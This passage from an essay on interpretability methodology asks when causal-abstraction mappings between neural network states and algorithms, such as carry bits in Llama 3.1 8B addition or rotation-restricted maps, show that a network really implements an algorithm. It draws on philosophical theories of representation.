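The researchers found a case like this in how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Rotations didn't find a state for the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping found two dimensions that let the researchers control the tens digit. Deleting these dimensions only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that backup components might have compensated for the deletion, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use these dimensions for the carry.

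They also found that, within the two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. When they applied the same kind of mapping to a feature that a model does use, whether a subject is singular or plural, the two directions could line up.

The misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 relied on a part of the state that could not influence the output. In the new cases, both directions may be active and have uses elsewhere in the network, so removing disconnected parts of a state might not expose the mistake.

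### Natural vehicles and independent content

Some philosophers would instead allow only natural parts of a system to serve as vehicles, but it is hard to say which parts are natural. One option is to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of network variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under interventions even when we don't know where the network represents each variable, and that such groups provide that information. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds two precautions, penalising mappings that ignore causal influences and intervening on several variables at once. It describes all three measures, including the grouping, as only partial protection against contrived mappings.

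The theorem still holds if we require separate groups and simultaneous swaps, because its translation already gives each variable its own coordinate and covers swaps of several variables. Requiring groups of *neurons* would exclude the translation, but it would also exclude the states in the earlier AND network, which lie along directions tilted 20 degrees from its neurons.

Another reply is to determine what the states represent before deciding which algorithm the network implements, as Shagrir and Sprevak suggest. This would require independent evidence about what the intermediate states represent, because the theorem already holds the content of the inputs and outputs fixed. The information those states carry can't be that evidence, since every coordinate in the proof carries all the information about the input.

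A theory based on history, such as Dretske's, does better because an untrained network has no suitable history, so its states would represent nothing, however well a mapping scored. For a trained network, the theory would still need a criterion for which states training selected because of the information they carry, and researchers would have to find those states without relying on the mapping in dispute.

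### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's surprising consequence. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if *any* translation makes the two match, because a researcher could, at least in principle, use that translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they don't think every algorithm a network implements is a good explanation of what the network does.

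If we only wanted to explain how one unchanging network handles a fixed list of inputs, they think it would be hard to ask for more than such a match. But we usually also want to predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. An algorithm helps with this only if new inputs put the right vehicles into the right states, which is more likely if the vehicles are native to how the network works. In 2007, Shea made the related proposal that we should attribute representations to a network only if they play a central role in how it generalises.

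There is good evidence that this test can separate real matches from contrived ones. In the experiment on Pythia, the test sentences were new, but the maps had been trained on the names in them, and the non-linear maps did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the non-linear maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

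The result also shows that the choice of new inputs matters, since the untrained model had passed a test with new sentences. The theorem guarantees that some translation works for *every* input, including those with new names. The test still helps because researchers are unlikely to find such a translation from a limited sample unless it reflects how the network works.

Even a demanding test of this kind might not expose the false carry. In the small example, c correctly indicates whether each sum has a carry, so the swaps would keep working on new sums. But if the network used c, deleting it should cause errors, and it would not. Researchers should therefore test what a mapping implies about removing a state as well as about swapping it.

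Predictions about further training could provide another test. If a model with a general adder is trained to read numbers in an unfamiliar notation, it might only need to learn to convert them into the operand states it already uses. The same swaps should then work on sums in the new notation. The study by Huang and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues cite in support of their view, tested altered versions of tasks, not models after further training.

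### Stating the limit on the mapping

Suppose a researcher reports that swapping a state in a network that adds two numbers changes the answer just as a change to the first number should. If the researcher allowed any mapping, this is almost no evidence that the state represents the first number, because another mapping would have made it stand for the second. The result is informative if the researcher considered only planes that a rotation can pick out and found none that worked in an untrained copy of the network.

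The evidence about the trained equality network has this form, since rotations could match the algorithm to that network but not to small untrained ones. The restriction to rotations also ruled out the rival account that the network stores the identity of the first object.

The limit can also come from a hypothesis about the code. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had specific periods, which left little room to fit it to whatever the model did. If the helix had worked equally well with shuffled numbers, we would have learned little from their result about how GPT-J represents the numbers it adds.
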